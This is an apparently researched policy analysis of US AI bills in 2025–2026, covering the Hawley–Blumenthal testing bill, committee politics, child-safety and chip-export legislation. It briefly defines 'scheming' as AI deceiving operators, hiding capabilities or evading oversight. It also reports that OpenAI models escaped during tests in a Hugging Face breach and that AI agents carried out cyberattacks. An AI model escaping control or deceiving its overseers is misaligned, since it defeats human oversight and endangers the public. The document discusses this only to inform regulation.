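Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill on 29 September 2025, three months after the Senate removed the ban on enforcing state AI laws. FedScoop contrasted the bill with Trump's move away from Biden's safety-centred approach. The bill went to the committee led by Cruz, who wanted federal law to preempt state AI laws, but it contains nothing about state laws.

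### How the bill would work

The five-section *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* covers any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that Biometric Update described as high enough to cover only the most capable models. It defines a "developer" as anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in commerce, including a company that has only taken steps to begin training one. Developers would therefore have duties before they had a product to sell.

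Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the energy secretary would have to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Its staff would run standardised, classified tests to estimate how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident". The definition covers loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, threats to critical infrastructure, and a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. It also covers "scheming", in which a system deceives its operators, for instance by hiding what it can do or trying to evade their oversight.

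Testers would have to use jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its restrictions) at least as strong as those they expected from real attackers. They would also need red teams (groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses) about as skilled as sophisticated malicious actors. Each company would then receive a formal report on the risks.

Developers would have to take part in the programme and, on request, give the Energy Department whatever it needed to run the tests. That could include a system's code, training data and weights, and details of its architecture and training. The weights are the most sensitive, because anyone who has them can run a copy of the model.

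The bill would bar anyone from deploying a covered system without meeting both duties, and it counts releasing an open-source model as deployment. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. The AI Kill Switch Act, by comparison, caps its ordinary fines at $2 million a day.

The bill sets no standard that a model must meet in testing. A company could hand over its weights, receive a report describing serious dangers and release the model the next day without breaking this law. The text contains no approval step, although Biometric Update described the scheme as "pre-market approvals". But the bill neither defines participation nor sets a deadline for the tests, so an energy secretary could argue that a company had not participated until testing was complete, and hold up a release for months. Depending on how officials and courts interpret "participation", the bill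 could work as a disclosure rule or give the government an open-ended power to delay releases.

The programme's stated purpose is to give Congress evidence to use in regulating AI. Within 360 days, the secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including standards, certification, licensing and continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. The secretary would have to update the plan at least once a year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Permanent regulation would still need another law, so in that respect the sponsors were asking Congress for a smaller commitment than the fines suggest.

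### Objections to the bill

Opponents had serious arguments on the merits. In *Review*, a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, Coyle (2025) argued that although the bill gave the Energy Department no explicit power to regulate, compulsory disclosure backed by fines was regulation in practice and was certain to grow. He also objected that the bill would not stop the department from sharing the information it collected, either on its own initiative or in response to public records requests under the Freedom of Information Act.

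The risk from public records requests is probably smaller than Coyle suggested, because the Freedom of Information Act already lets agencies withhold trade secrets and classified material. Theft is a bigger worry, because the department could end up holding the weights of every leading American model, which foreign intelligence services would want, and the bill sets no requirements for securing them. As Coyle noted, the bill also provides no new money, so the department would have to recruit elite testers and protect the models with its existing budget.

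The computing threshold could miss dangerous systems. Computing power is easier to measure than capability, but developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of it. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after a joint resolution of Congress approving it became law. Congress would probably be slow to approve a new definition, since it has been slow to pass the first one.

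Some of the definitions are also very broad. "Loss of control" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, which describes many ordinary chatbot errors. The breadth is less of a problem because an incident would carry no penalty and the definition mainly guides testers. But a report that counted trivial failures to follow instructions alongside attempts to escape would be of little use to Congress. It is hard to see how a test of a single model could measure its effect on the labour market.

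Biometric Update suggested that the bill's most controversial clause might be the one on superintelligence. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the secretary would have to draw up options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization". The clause would not give anyone the power to nationalise a company, but it made the bill easier to portray as extreme. The sponsors could have dropped it without changing any of the duties on developers.

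Daniel Ho, of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, warned that "pre-deployment testing is important, but it is not enough". He urged lawmakers to add a system for reporting harmful events after release, which the Hawley–Blumenthal bill lacks.

The omission became more important after the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. OpenAI's models escaped during the company's own tests, so a ban on deployment would not have prevented the breach. The bill also would not have required OpenAI to tell the government about it. The programme might have helped only if the department had asked for the models beforehand and found the same behaviour.

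Supporters answered that some testing was better than none. Blumenthal said that AI companies had "rushed to market" with unsafe products that often lacked basic testing. MacKenzie, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI rules, argued for the bill in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, stressing that developers would have to submit their systems for tests of weaponisation and loss of control before release.

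Most of the objections concern details that senators could have fixed in a committee markup by adding a budget, a deadline for tests, a reporting duty and limits on sharing. The bill's flaws may explain why few senators pressed for it, but they don't explain well why it never got a markup.

### Why it went to Cruz's committee

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act was probably referred to the Senate Commerce Committee because of its main subject, though the official record gives no reason. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted to regulate companies that offer AI systems in interstate commerce, and Senate rules assign both interstate commerce and science and technology policy to that committee. The bill would also give the energy secretary a new programme, but referral depends on a bill's main subject, not the department that would carry it out, so this did not send it to the Energy and Natural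 Resources Committee.

The Energy Department had practical advantages: it runs some of the world's most capable supercomputers and has long experience in national security research. But Cruz's committee oversees the Commerce Department, which has its own AI safety researchers, as Reuters reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The plan Cruz discussed with Thune and Klobuchar in September 2026 would have given the testing power to the commerce secretary.

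Cantwell also turned to the Commerce Department. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, she proposed on 7 October that the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology write the safety standards, with continuous testing by government and independent experts. Leading members of both parties therefore preferred to build on a department they already oversaw, so even a chair who wanted mandatory testing might have replaced the Hawley–Blumenthal text with a new draft.

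### Cruz's priorities as chair

Cruz wanted Congress to remove obstacles to AI before it added any. In May 2025 he held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race", where he suggested the moratorium on state laws. The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, and Brad Smith of Microsoft. None came from a group that campaigns for safety rules.

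On 10 September 2025, less than three weeks before Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act. It would let companies ask the White House science office to waive or modify federal rules that got in the way of their AI products. Each waiver would last two years and be renewable for up to ten years in total. Cruz presented it as part of a light-touch approach that would help the United States stay ahead of China.

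Cruz wrote his bill because he thought existing federal rules, many of which predate modern AI, were holding companies back. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote theirs because they worried that no federal rule covered the most dangerous systems. Both could be right, and in principle the senators could have combined the bills into a law that relaxed, for example, an old rule on medical software while requiring tests of frontier models.

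Cruz did not oppose every federal rule. By September 2026 he was taking part in talks about a duty of care, which would legally require developers to take reasonable precautions against causing harm. So the bill's failure to advance doesn't prove that he opposed mandatory testing in principle.

Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws, which gave him a tactical reason to wait. If the committee had sent a testing bill to the floor alone, he would have lost the chance to trade it for preemption.

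Keeping the bill off the agenda also had few drawbacks for Cruz. A markup would have forced Republicans to choose publicly between AI companies and voters worried about AI, and would have given Democrats a chance to offer amendments. The public record does not establish why the bill stalled.

It also doesn't show whether the bill had enough votes to pass the committee. Republicans hold 15 of the committee's 28 seats, so even with every Democrat's support, the bill would have needed two Republican votes.

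### The bill's first year

The bill gained one of those Republicans in March 2026, when Blackburn, who sat on the committee and chaired one of its subcommittees, became a cosponsor. She released her Trump America AI Act the same week. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that the bill might now have enough influence behind it to be considered in committee, but warned that opposition from the AI industry could still stop it.

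Blackburn's support made no visible difference. In June 2026, LegisLetter's bill-tracking page *S. 2938* still showed the September 2025 referral as the latest action. No hearing or markup on the bill is known. A tracker would normally record a committee vote, but it could miss a hearing where witnesses only discussed the proposal.

The White House moved part of the way towards the bill's approach. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily submit advanced models to the government for testing up to 30 days before they planned to release them to other partners.

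The administration had also forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Five Democratic senators complained on 3 August that this "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" was hurting American competitiveness, and argued that the government needed a framework in law so that companies would know the rules in advance.

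The June order weakens one explanation for the committee's inaction. After it, Cruz could no longer assume that the White House objected to government testing before release, and his committee still did nothing with the bill. But the order also gave opponents a new argument, that Congress should see how the voluntary system worked before making testing compulsory. By August the administration had not said publicly what that system contained or when companies would start using it.

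In September 2026, a year after introducing the bill, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote in a letter that Solender reported on 15 September. They cited the recent cyberattacks by groups of AI agents as proof of the danger and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". The letter was a sign that they no longer expected the committee to act. The Senate could have taken up the bill without the committee if no senator had objected.

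House Speaker Johnson had warned Congress not to "smother American innovation" with overly burdensome rules. He had already signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess ending after the election, so even a successful Senate vote that month could not have produced a law before November. Senators then left for their own recess without advancing any broad AI measure.

The sponsors were also competing with dozens of other bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, which members of the two chambers had introduced by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Thune had to consider a year-old bill with few cosponsors while helping to negotiate a different one.

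### Bills that went to other committees

If Cruz was the main obstacle, similar bills should have done better in committees he did not chair. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is the most useful comparison because it also dealt with the dangers of AI and had sponsors in both parties, but required far less of companies.

Its supporters often point to Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how he risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter about confidentiality agreements that stopped them from raising concerns. Existing whistleblower laws generally protect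 people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried the signatories were not illegal.

The bill would fill part of that gap by protecting current and former employees and contractors who report a security weakness, a breach of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a worker who suffered retaliation could win their job back and double their lost pay. The bill offers no reward for reporting and would not require companies to test, disclose or delay anything.

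Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans, Blackburn and Hawley, and three Democrats, Klobuchar, Chris Coons of Delaware and Brian Schatz of Hawaii. The Senate sent it to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee (HELP), presumably because it concerns employment. Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote to the committee's chair, Louisiana Republican Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. As of June 2026, the bill had only six cosponsors and no recorded action since the referral.

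HELP had time for other technology bills. In November 2025, six months after Grassley introduced his bill, Cassidy introduced a bill to extend privacy rules to health data from apps and wearable devices. His committee approved it 22–0 on 30 July 2026, after he had substantially rewritten it, according to Mondaq's *HIPRA Advances Out Of Senate HELP Committee*. The bill would impose duties on companies, including limits on the data they could keep. Republicans on the committee were therefore willing to regulate technology companies when the chair made it a priority.

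In late September 2026, Grassley tried to bypass the committee by asking for unanimous consent. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It's not clear who objected. Committee chairs were probably not the only obstacle, since the request failed even though it bypassed Cassidy.

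Hawley and Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act on the same day as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would treat AI systems as products, so that people they harmed could sue developers over defective designs. The Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee, whose chair was Grassley, Hawley's ally on whistleblowers. No committee vote on it is known, and Hawley was still calling for a liability law at the end of September 2026, so it had not become law by then. The bill mainly addresses everyday harm, and business groups have fought new grounds for lawsuits for decades, so its failure to advance is weak evidence about the prospects of bills on catastrophic risk.

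Durbin had more success with a narrower right to sue. On 13 January 2026, according to Steptoe, the Senate passed his bill to let victims of non-consensual sexual deepfakes sue. The Senate could therefore pass a bipartisan AI bill when the harm was obvious and the defendants were mostly the people who made or spread the images, not the companies that built the most advanced models.

The whistleblower bill's delay greatly weakens the claim that Cruz personally stopped catastrophic-risk legislation. It was a modest bill from a senior Republican, yet it sat for 16 months in Cassidy's committee, and nothing suggests that Cassidy was hostile to it. The testing bill would probably have stalled there too, since it would have required much more of companies and had fewer Republican supporters.

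The evidence supports the broader claim, that chairs decide which bills advance, much better. Cassidy advanced his own bill but not Grassley's. Cruz spent his first year on preemption and waivers and did not advance Hawley's bill. But a chair can neglect a bill without opposing it. If Cassidy simply had other priorities, Grassley's bill stalled because of the ordinary competition for time that stops most bills, and the same may be partly true of Cruz and Hawley's bill.

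Committee approval also did not guarantee a floor vote. The House Science Committee approved 11 AI bills in July 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Thune–Klobuchar bill had also stalled after committee approval in the previous Congress. A markup of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have improved its text and shown who supported it, but would probably not have been enough to make it law.

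Hawley chaired a subcommittee on disaster management under the Senate's Homeland Security Committee, and in September 2026 he used that position to open an investigation into OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack. His letter to Altman contained 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. He also held a hearing on 30 September. But his subcommittee could not send bills to the floor, including those referred to the Commerce Committee.

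At the hearing, Hawley mainly promoted a different idea, a planned bill that would make companies liable for recklessly designing AI agents that caused damage and users liable for deploying agents recklessly. "It's the people who made it who should be responsible," he said, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He said he did not know whether AI threatened human existence, and complained about executives who talked about the end of the world while avoiding blame for the harm their products did. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) noted that his call for new rules put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

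## Child-safety bills, 2025 to 2026, and whether they displaced catastrophic-risk bills

In October 2025, about a month after introducing their testing bill, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions (chatbots designed to act as a friend, partner or therapist) for anyone under 18. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee, on which both men sit, and the committee approved it 22 to 0 on 30 April 2026, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The testing bill had still not had a markup. The GUARD Act may have advanced partly because Grassley chairs Judiciary, but Hawley's AI LEAD Act had stalled in the same committee, so the GUARD Act's subject probably helped too.

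### Why child safety was the easier subject

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from the Orlando area, took his own life after talking with a Character.AI chatbot. His family's lawsuit alleges that the chatbot drew him into a sexual attachment and dismissed his references to suicide. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had urged him to keep his suicidal thoughts from his family. The Senate Judiciary Committee received both families' accounts as testimony, according to The Western Journal's *Congress Moves to Protect Children from the Dangers of AI Chatbots*. Character.AI and Google later agreed to settle lawsuits from several families, according to the legislative news site Legis1.

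Sponsors of catastrophic-risk bills had no grieving families to testify for them, even after the Hugging Face breach. Until July 2026 they had relied mainly on forecasts and laboratory tests.

Bereaved parents also made it harder for a chair to leave a bill off the agenda without explanation. At a rally in May 2026, dozens of people chanted "Mark it up, mark it up!" at Cruz. He promised to bring the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) before his committee but gave no firm date. When the committee took it up three months later, one senator asked whether the parents could stand and say their children's names, according to Connecticut Public's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal’s Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). Advocacy groups supported the testing bill, but it had no similar group of bereaved parents campaigning for it.

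The subject also suited both parties. Cruz talked about giving parents more control and Cantwell about holding companies accountable for how they design their products, and the same bill could satisfy both. Republicans could also support one without defying the White House, since Trump's December 2025 order exempted state child-safety laws and his March 2026 framework had a section on child protection.

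The bills had broad support, but their design drew criticism. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) argued that each new technology sets off a legislative reflex to "protect the children". She objected that many chatbot bills copied age checks and blanket bans that had already proved ineffective for social media.

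### The one that became law

Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 13 February 2025, the House passed it 409 to 2 on 28 April, and Trump signed it on 19 May. The act became fully enforceable in the first half of 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Making Sense of the Major Changes for Minors Online* (2026).

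The Take It Down Act faced almost none of the usual obstacles. Its sponsor chaired the Senate committee responsible for it, First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for it, and no senator objected. Its duties fell on people who post nonconsensual intimate images and on the platforms that host them, so AI developers had little reason to oppose it.

Cruz calls the Take It Down Act the only law Congress has enacted restricting AI. That description is generous, because the act also covers genuine intimate images and places no duty on companies whose models can produce fake ones. The 119th Congress could act quickly on a harm involving AI when the committee chair and the White House both wanted it to, but the act is a poor guide to how Congress would treat a duty on developers.

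The Take It Down Act can't have displaced any catastrophic-risk bill. Trump signed it four days after Grassley introduced the whistleblower bill and four months before senators introduced the testing bill.

### The bills that stalled

KOSA had far more support than any catastrophic-risk bill. It would give social media, online games, messaging apps and video-streaming services a duty of care to protect minors from listed harms, such as sexual exploitation, eating disorders and suicidal behaviour, when they design features. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House never took it up, so Blackburn and Blumenthal had to start again in the 119th Congress. Cruz's committee had still not considered it at the end of July 2025 (Axios, *Tech policy bills to watch after recess*, 2025).

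The committee finally approved KOSA by voice vote on 5 August 2026. According to Cruz's remarks in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, the bill by then had 75 cosponsors, more than the 60 votes needed to end debate. But supporters still needed floor time, and Congress had only a few weeks in September, when it also had to fund the government.

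On 30 September, Blumenthal tried to speed up KOSA's passage by asking the Senate for unanimous consent. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He argued that the duty of care would push platforms to remove lawful speech to avoid liability, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*. The American Civil Liberties Union also opposed the bill on free-speech grounds. Senators then left for the election recess.

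The House had already passed its own version, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which combined parts of 14 bills, including a weaker KOSA and rules for chatbots. According to *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* (Bernard 2026), the Energy and Commerce Committee narrowly approved an early text in March. Its Republican chair, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, then negotiated a text that both could support. The House passed it on 29 June by 267 votes to 117, 11 votes more than the two-thirds majority required under the procedure it used.

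That text has no duty of care and would instead require companies to have "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" to address a shorter list of harms. Blackburn and Blumenthal called it "dead on arrival" in the Senate. On 3 November, 45 state and territorial attorneys general urged Congress to pass the Senate version (Biometric Update, *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*). By then, both chambers had voted for some form of KOSA, but in different Congresses, and they still had not agreed on a common text.

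The chatbot bills were newer and competed with one another. Before approving the GUARD Act, the Judiciary Committee limited the bill's age checks to companion chatbots. It also set fines of up to $250,000 per offence for companies whose chatbots engage minors in sexual conversations or push them towards self-harm. As of June 2026, the House version had not yet been marked up, according to The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots* (2026).

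On 28 April, two days before the GUARD Act vote, Cruz and Schatz introduced a milder alternative, the CHATBOT Act. It would require family accounts through which parents could supervise their children's use, and teenagers would need a parent's consent to open an account. The GUARD Act, sponsored by Hawley and Blumenthal, would ban AI companions for minors. Cruz voted for the GUARD Act in committee but said it needed revision. By the end of July, two more bipartisan pairs of senators had introduced chatbot bills.

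The table shows the furthest stage each of the main bills is known to have reached. After the November election, the National Law Review reported that none of the bills on minors online that Congress considered in 2026 had become law.

| Bill | What it would do | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Criminalise non-consensual intimate images and require their removal | Signed into law, 19 May 2025 |
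| KOSA (Senate) | Impose a duty of care towards minors on platforms | Committee approval, 5 August 2026; unanimous consent blocked, 30 September |
| COPPA 2.0 | Extend children's online privacy rules to teenagers | Passed by the Senate, March 2026 |
| KIDS Act | Combine child-safety measures, including a weaker KOSA | Passed by the House, 29 June 2026 |
| GUARD Act | Ban AI companions for minors | Senate committee approval, 30 April 2026 |
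| House chatbot-disclosure bill | Require disclosures when a company knows that a user is a child | House committee approval, March 2026 |
| CHATBOT Act | Require family accounts and parental consent | Senate committee approval, 5 August 2026 |

The KIDS Act contains chatbot rules, so the House may in effect have passed the chatbot-disclosure bill as well. CNA, a Singaporean news channel that reported the committee approval, did not link the two bills.

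Child-safety bills got through committees and sometimes through one chamber, which no catastrophic-risk bill did, but their advantage was much smaller at the last stages. KOSA stalled despite years of campaigning by parents, so the remoteness of catastrophic risks is not enough to explain why the testing bill failed.

### Did child safety crowd out catastrophic risk?

Child-safety bills took up very little floor time, which is evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that they used up the time for catastrophic-risk bills. The House used its fast procedure for the KIDS Act, the Senate passed COPPA 2.0 by unanimous consent, and KOSA never reached a full Senate debate in this Congress. The Commerce Committee's August markup lasted about an hour.

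Even so, that markup is the best direct evidence for displacement. The committee considered five child-safety bills and postponed a larger AI framework until after the August recess. Legis1 presented this as a choice to focus on specific harms to minors instead of broader regulation. But Franklin Square Tech Weekly, a technology policy newsletter, reported that senators were still negotiating over mandatory safety testing, government oversight and how developers should reduce risks.

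The child-safety bills had finished texts and the framework did not. The bills probably weren't the obstacle, though, because the framework still didn't move in September, after the committee had dealt with them. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. Demands on negotiators' time may have mattered more, since Cruz, Cantwell and Blackburn were involved in both subjects, but little is public about how they and their staff divided their time.

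Child-safety bills could also have displaced catastrophic-risk bills by using up preemption as a bargaining chip. The industry strongly wanted limits on state AI laws, and Congress could trade them for other legislation only once. When Blackburn abandoned the moratorium deal in 2025, she said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed measures such as KOSA and an online privacy framework (Axios, 2025). By June 2026 she was reportedly leading talks on such an exchange. Biometric Update's *US child safety bill advances as lawmakers debate age assurance, AI rules* described a package that would limit state AI regulation in return for KOSA, an app store law and the NO FAKES Act, which covers imitations of a person's voice or likeness.

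If that package had passed, AI companies would have won much of what they wanted from Congress without accepting any testing or reporting duty. Supporters of catastrophic-risk bills would then have had far less to offer Cruz. According to NAMIC (2026), an insurers' trade association, Cruz said on 21 July that he intended to mark up Blackburn's bill if she introduced it with narrow preemption language, and that he expected to support it. IAPP reported that Trump met both senators but gave no final endorsement.

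Democrats rejected the exchange. On a press call with Cantwell, Blumenthal said, "Preemption should not be a part of it, period" (Casper 2026, *Democratic Senators Oppose ‘Weak’ House Kids Online Safety Act*). The KOSA text that the committee approved in August left states free to pass stronger protections. Preemption was therefore still available to trade when the frontier talks stalled, so the child-safety package did not threaten the catastrophic-risk bills in this way, though it occupied some of the same senators for at least two months.

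The fight over AI policy had earlier delayed child-safety legislation. After the moratorium collapsed, Axios (2025) reported that the distraction might make it harder for House Republicans to return to KOSA. Cruz said he remained committed to the bill despite what Axios called a "messy fallout" with Blackburn, but his committee took more than a year to approve it.

Paul also blocked bills on both subjects. He had blocked Kennedy's kill-switch measure by 17 September, according to Bolt (2026), in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, about two weeks before he blocked KOSA. The Senate's rules, and the shortage of floor time that made unanimous consent attractive, explain these two failures better than competition between the bills does.

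Sponsors still had to decide where to focus their effort. Blumenthal was a lead sponsor of both KOSA and the testing bill, and on September 30 he asked for unanimous consent for KOSA rather than the testing bill. This was a reasonable choice because KOSA had committee approval and many more cosponsors, but it suggests he thought KOSA was more likely to pass.

The loss of political credit is harder to test. A member who has voted to protect children from chatbots can tell voters that Congress is dealing with AI, and may feel less pressure to do more. The Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology and seven partner organisations made a related complaint, that the August package created no enforceable AI rules on transparency, discrimination or personal data for people of all ages (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). But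 interest in catastrophic risk grew after the child-safety votes. Warner, who had cosponsored the GUARD Act, introduced a bill on 21 July to set up a testing framework for frontier models, and the AI Kill Switch Act followed two days later.

### Did the child-safety bills build a coalition?

Warner's record instead supports the view that child-safety bills brought together the people who later backed rules for frontier models. Hawley, Blumenthal and Blackburn were leading sponsors of child-safety bills and also sponsored the testing bill. Klobuchar worked with Cruz on the TAKE IT DOWN Act and was discussing frontier-model rules with him and Thune by September 2026. Schatz cosponsored Grassley's whistleblower bill before he wrote the CHATBOT Act with Cruz.

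Much of this cooperation began before the bills that supposedly produced it. Hawley and Blumenthal had worked together on AI since 2023, as had Thune and Klobuchar. These senators were already interested in regulating technology companies, and child safety was one of several areas where they could do so.

Blackburn and Cruz are more likely to have really changed their positions. Blackburn had campaigned for KOSA for years before she joined the testing bill in March 2026. Cruz focused on preemption and waivers in 2025, wrote a bill imposing duties on chatbot companies in April 2026, and was discussing a duty of care for frontier developers by September. Working on chatbots may have made him more comfortable with regulating AI companies, but the Hugging Face breach happened after he wrote the chatbot bill and could equally explain why he began discussing a duty of care.

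The clearest legacy of the child-safety bills may be their approach to state laws. An early draft of the KIDS Act would have displaced state laws on similar subjects, but the version that passed kept those that were more protective. This change helped turn a narrow committee vote into a two-thirds majority on the floor. In November 2026, Trahan was considering a similar rule for the FRONTIER Act, under which federal law would displace only weaker state AI laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte, her Republican partner, had not agreed to the changes. The rule would not create the single national standard that many Republicans wanted.

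## Competition with China and the chip-export bills, 2025 to December 2026

Trump has long defended light regulation of AI as a way to stay ahead of China. At the launch of his Action Plan in July 2025, he said that "the greatest threat of all is to forfeit the race", according to *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank. He made the same argument against state AI laws, writing that "We are beating ALL COUNTRIES at this point in the race" but that the lead would not last if fifty states made the rules. Cruz also made this case for his waiver bill, while Johnson warned more generally about smothering innovation.

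### The argument and the replies

These remarks mostly state a conclusion. The strongest argument for it starts from the premise that the most capable AI systems will bring military, cyber and economic power, and that American companies lead Chinese ones by a limited margin. A US law binds companies that do business in the United States, but not a Chinese laboratory that builds models for the Chinese government. If the law delays American developers, their lead shrinks, and someone beyond the reach of Congress still builds the dangerous systems. A person who takes catastrophic risk seriously could oppose a testing law for this reason.

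The strength of the argument depends on how long a law would delay American companies and how far ahead of China they are. A month's delay matters little if the lead is a year but a great deal if it is six weeks. Trump's voluntary testing order of June 2026 allowed for up to 30 days, so the administration evidently thought American companies could wait about that long and still win. Government testers can also work while a company runs its own tests, which would shorten the delay.

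The Hawley–Blumenthal bill was more vulnerable to the objection because it set no deadline for the government's tests. A deadline would have solved most of the problem.

Other catastrophic-risk bills would have delayed AI companies very little. Grassley's whistleblower bill would not affect when a company releases a model. A company could lose its lead because of a shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act, but the government could issue one only in an emergency. If fear of China had been the main obstacle, the whistleblower bill should have moved first, but it was still pending in November 2026.

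An American lead in AI is also worth less if Chinese companies can copy the models. In August 2026 Senators Bill Hagerty (Republican, Tennessee) and Andy Kim (Democrat, New Jersey) introduced the BLADE Act, which would punish foreign companies for "distillation", or training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), from Hagerty's office, cites news reports that Chinese entities had done this on a large scale, often with fraudulent credentials. Supporters of safety rules can answer the China argument by saying that poor security at a developer erodes the American lead faster than a testing law would.

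That reply is stronger for security requirements than for testing. Distillation uses the answers a model gives to ordinary users, so testing the model for loss of control would not prevent it. The BLADE Act would have the government identify the foreign companies responsible, work with industry to detect them, and impose export controls and financial sanctions on them. It places no duty on American developers.

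Some members wanted both safety rules for AI developers and a tough policy on China. Moran, Obernolte and Lawler are the lead Republicans on the three bipartisan catastrophic-risk bills in the House, and BillTrack50 lists each of them as a cosponsor of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would restrict chip sales to China. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that campaigned for the testing bill, also supported AI OVERWATCH. In November 2026 Moran became a co-chair of the House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues report that its members want to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership.

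### Why chip exports are a useful test

Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. The Commerce Department decides which advanced chips companies may sell to China. If Congress was slow to regulate AI because it feared losing the race with China, bills to tighten the limits on those sales should have advanced easily. They should have run into trouble too if the reason was reluctance to burden the industry or defy the White House.

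The table shows the main bills and their status as of 4 December 2026. Lawmakers considered the BLADE Act for the same package, although it is not a chip bill.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | What it would do | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Jim Banks (Republican, Indiana) | Give American buyers priority over buyers in China and other restricted countries | Passed by the Senate inside its defence bill, October 2025; left out of the final bill |
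| AI OVERWATCH Act | Brian Mast (Republican, Florida) in the House; Banks and Elizabeth Warren (Democrat, Massachusetts) in the Senate | Restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China and give Congress a larger role | House committee approval, 42–2, January 2026; leaders' approval for the fiscal 2027 defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Tom Cotton (Republican, Arkansas) in the Senate | Require a way to track exported chips | House committee approval of a similar bill, 42–0, March 2026; leaders' approval for the defence bill |
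| MATCH Act | Pete Ricketts (Republican, Nebraska), with Kim and others | Press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China | Leaders' approval for the defence bill |
| BLADE Act | Hagerty and Kim | Punish foreign companies that distil American models | Introduced August 2026; considered for the defence bill |

### How the GAIN AI Act lost in 2025

Banks's bill would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China. Roger Wicker of Mississippi, the Republican chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, included the bill in his manager's amendment, a package of changes to the defence bill for fiscal year 2026. In September 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, urged Senate Republicans to take it out. According to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), the administration worried that the bill would undermine its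 strategy of selling American chips around the world and conflict with recent deals with China.

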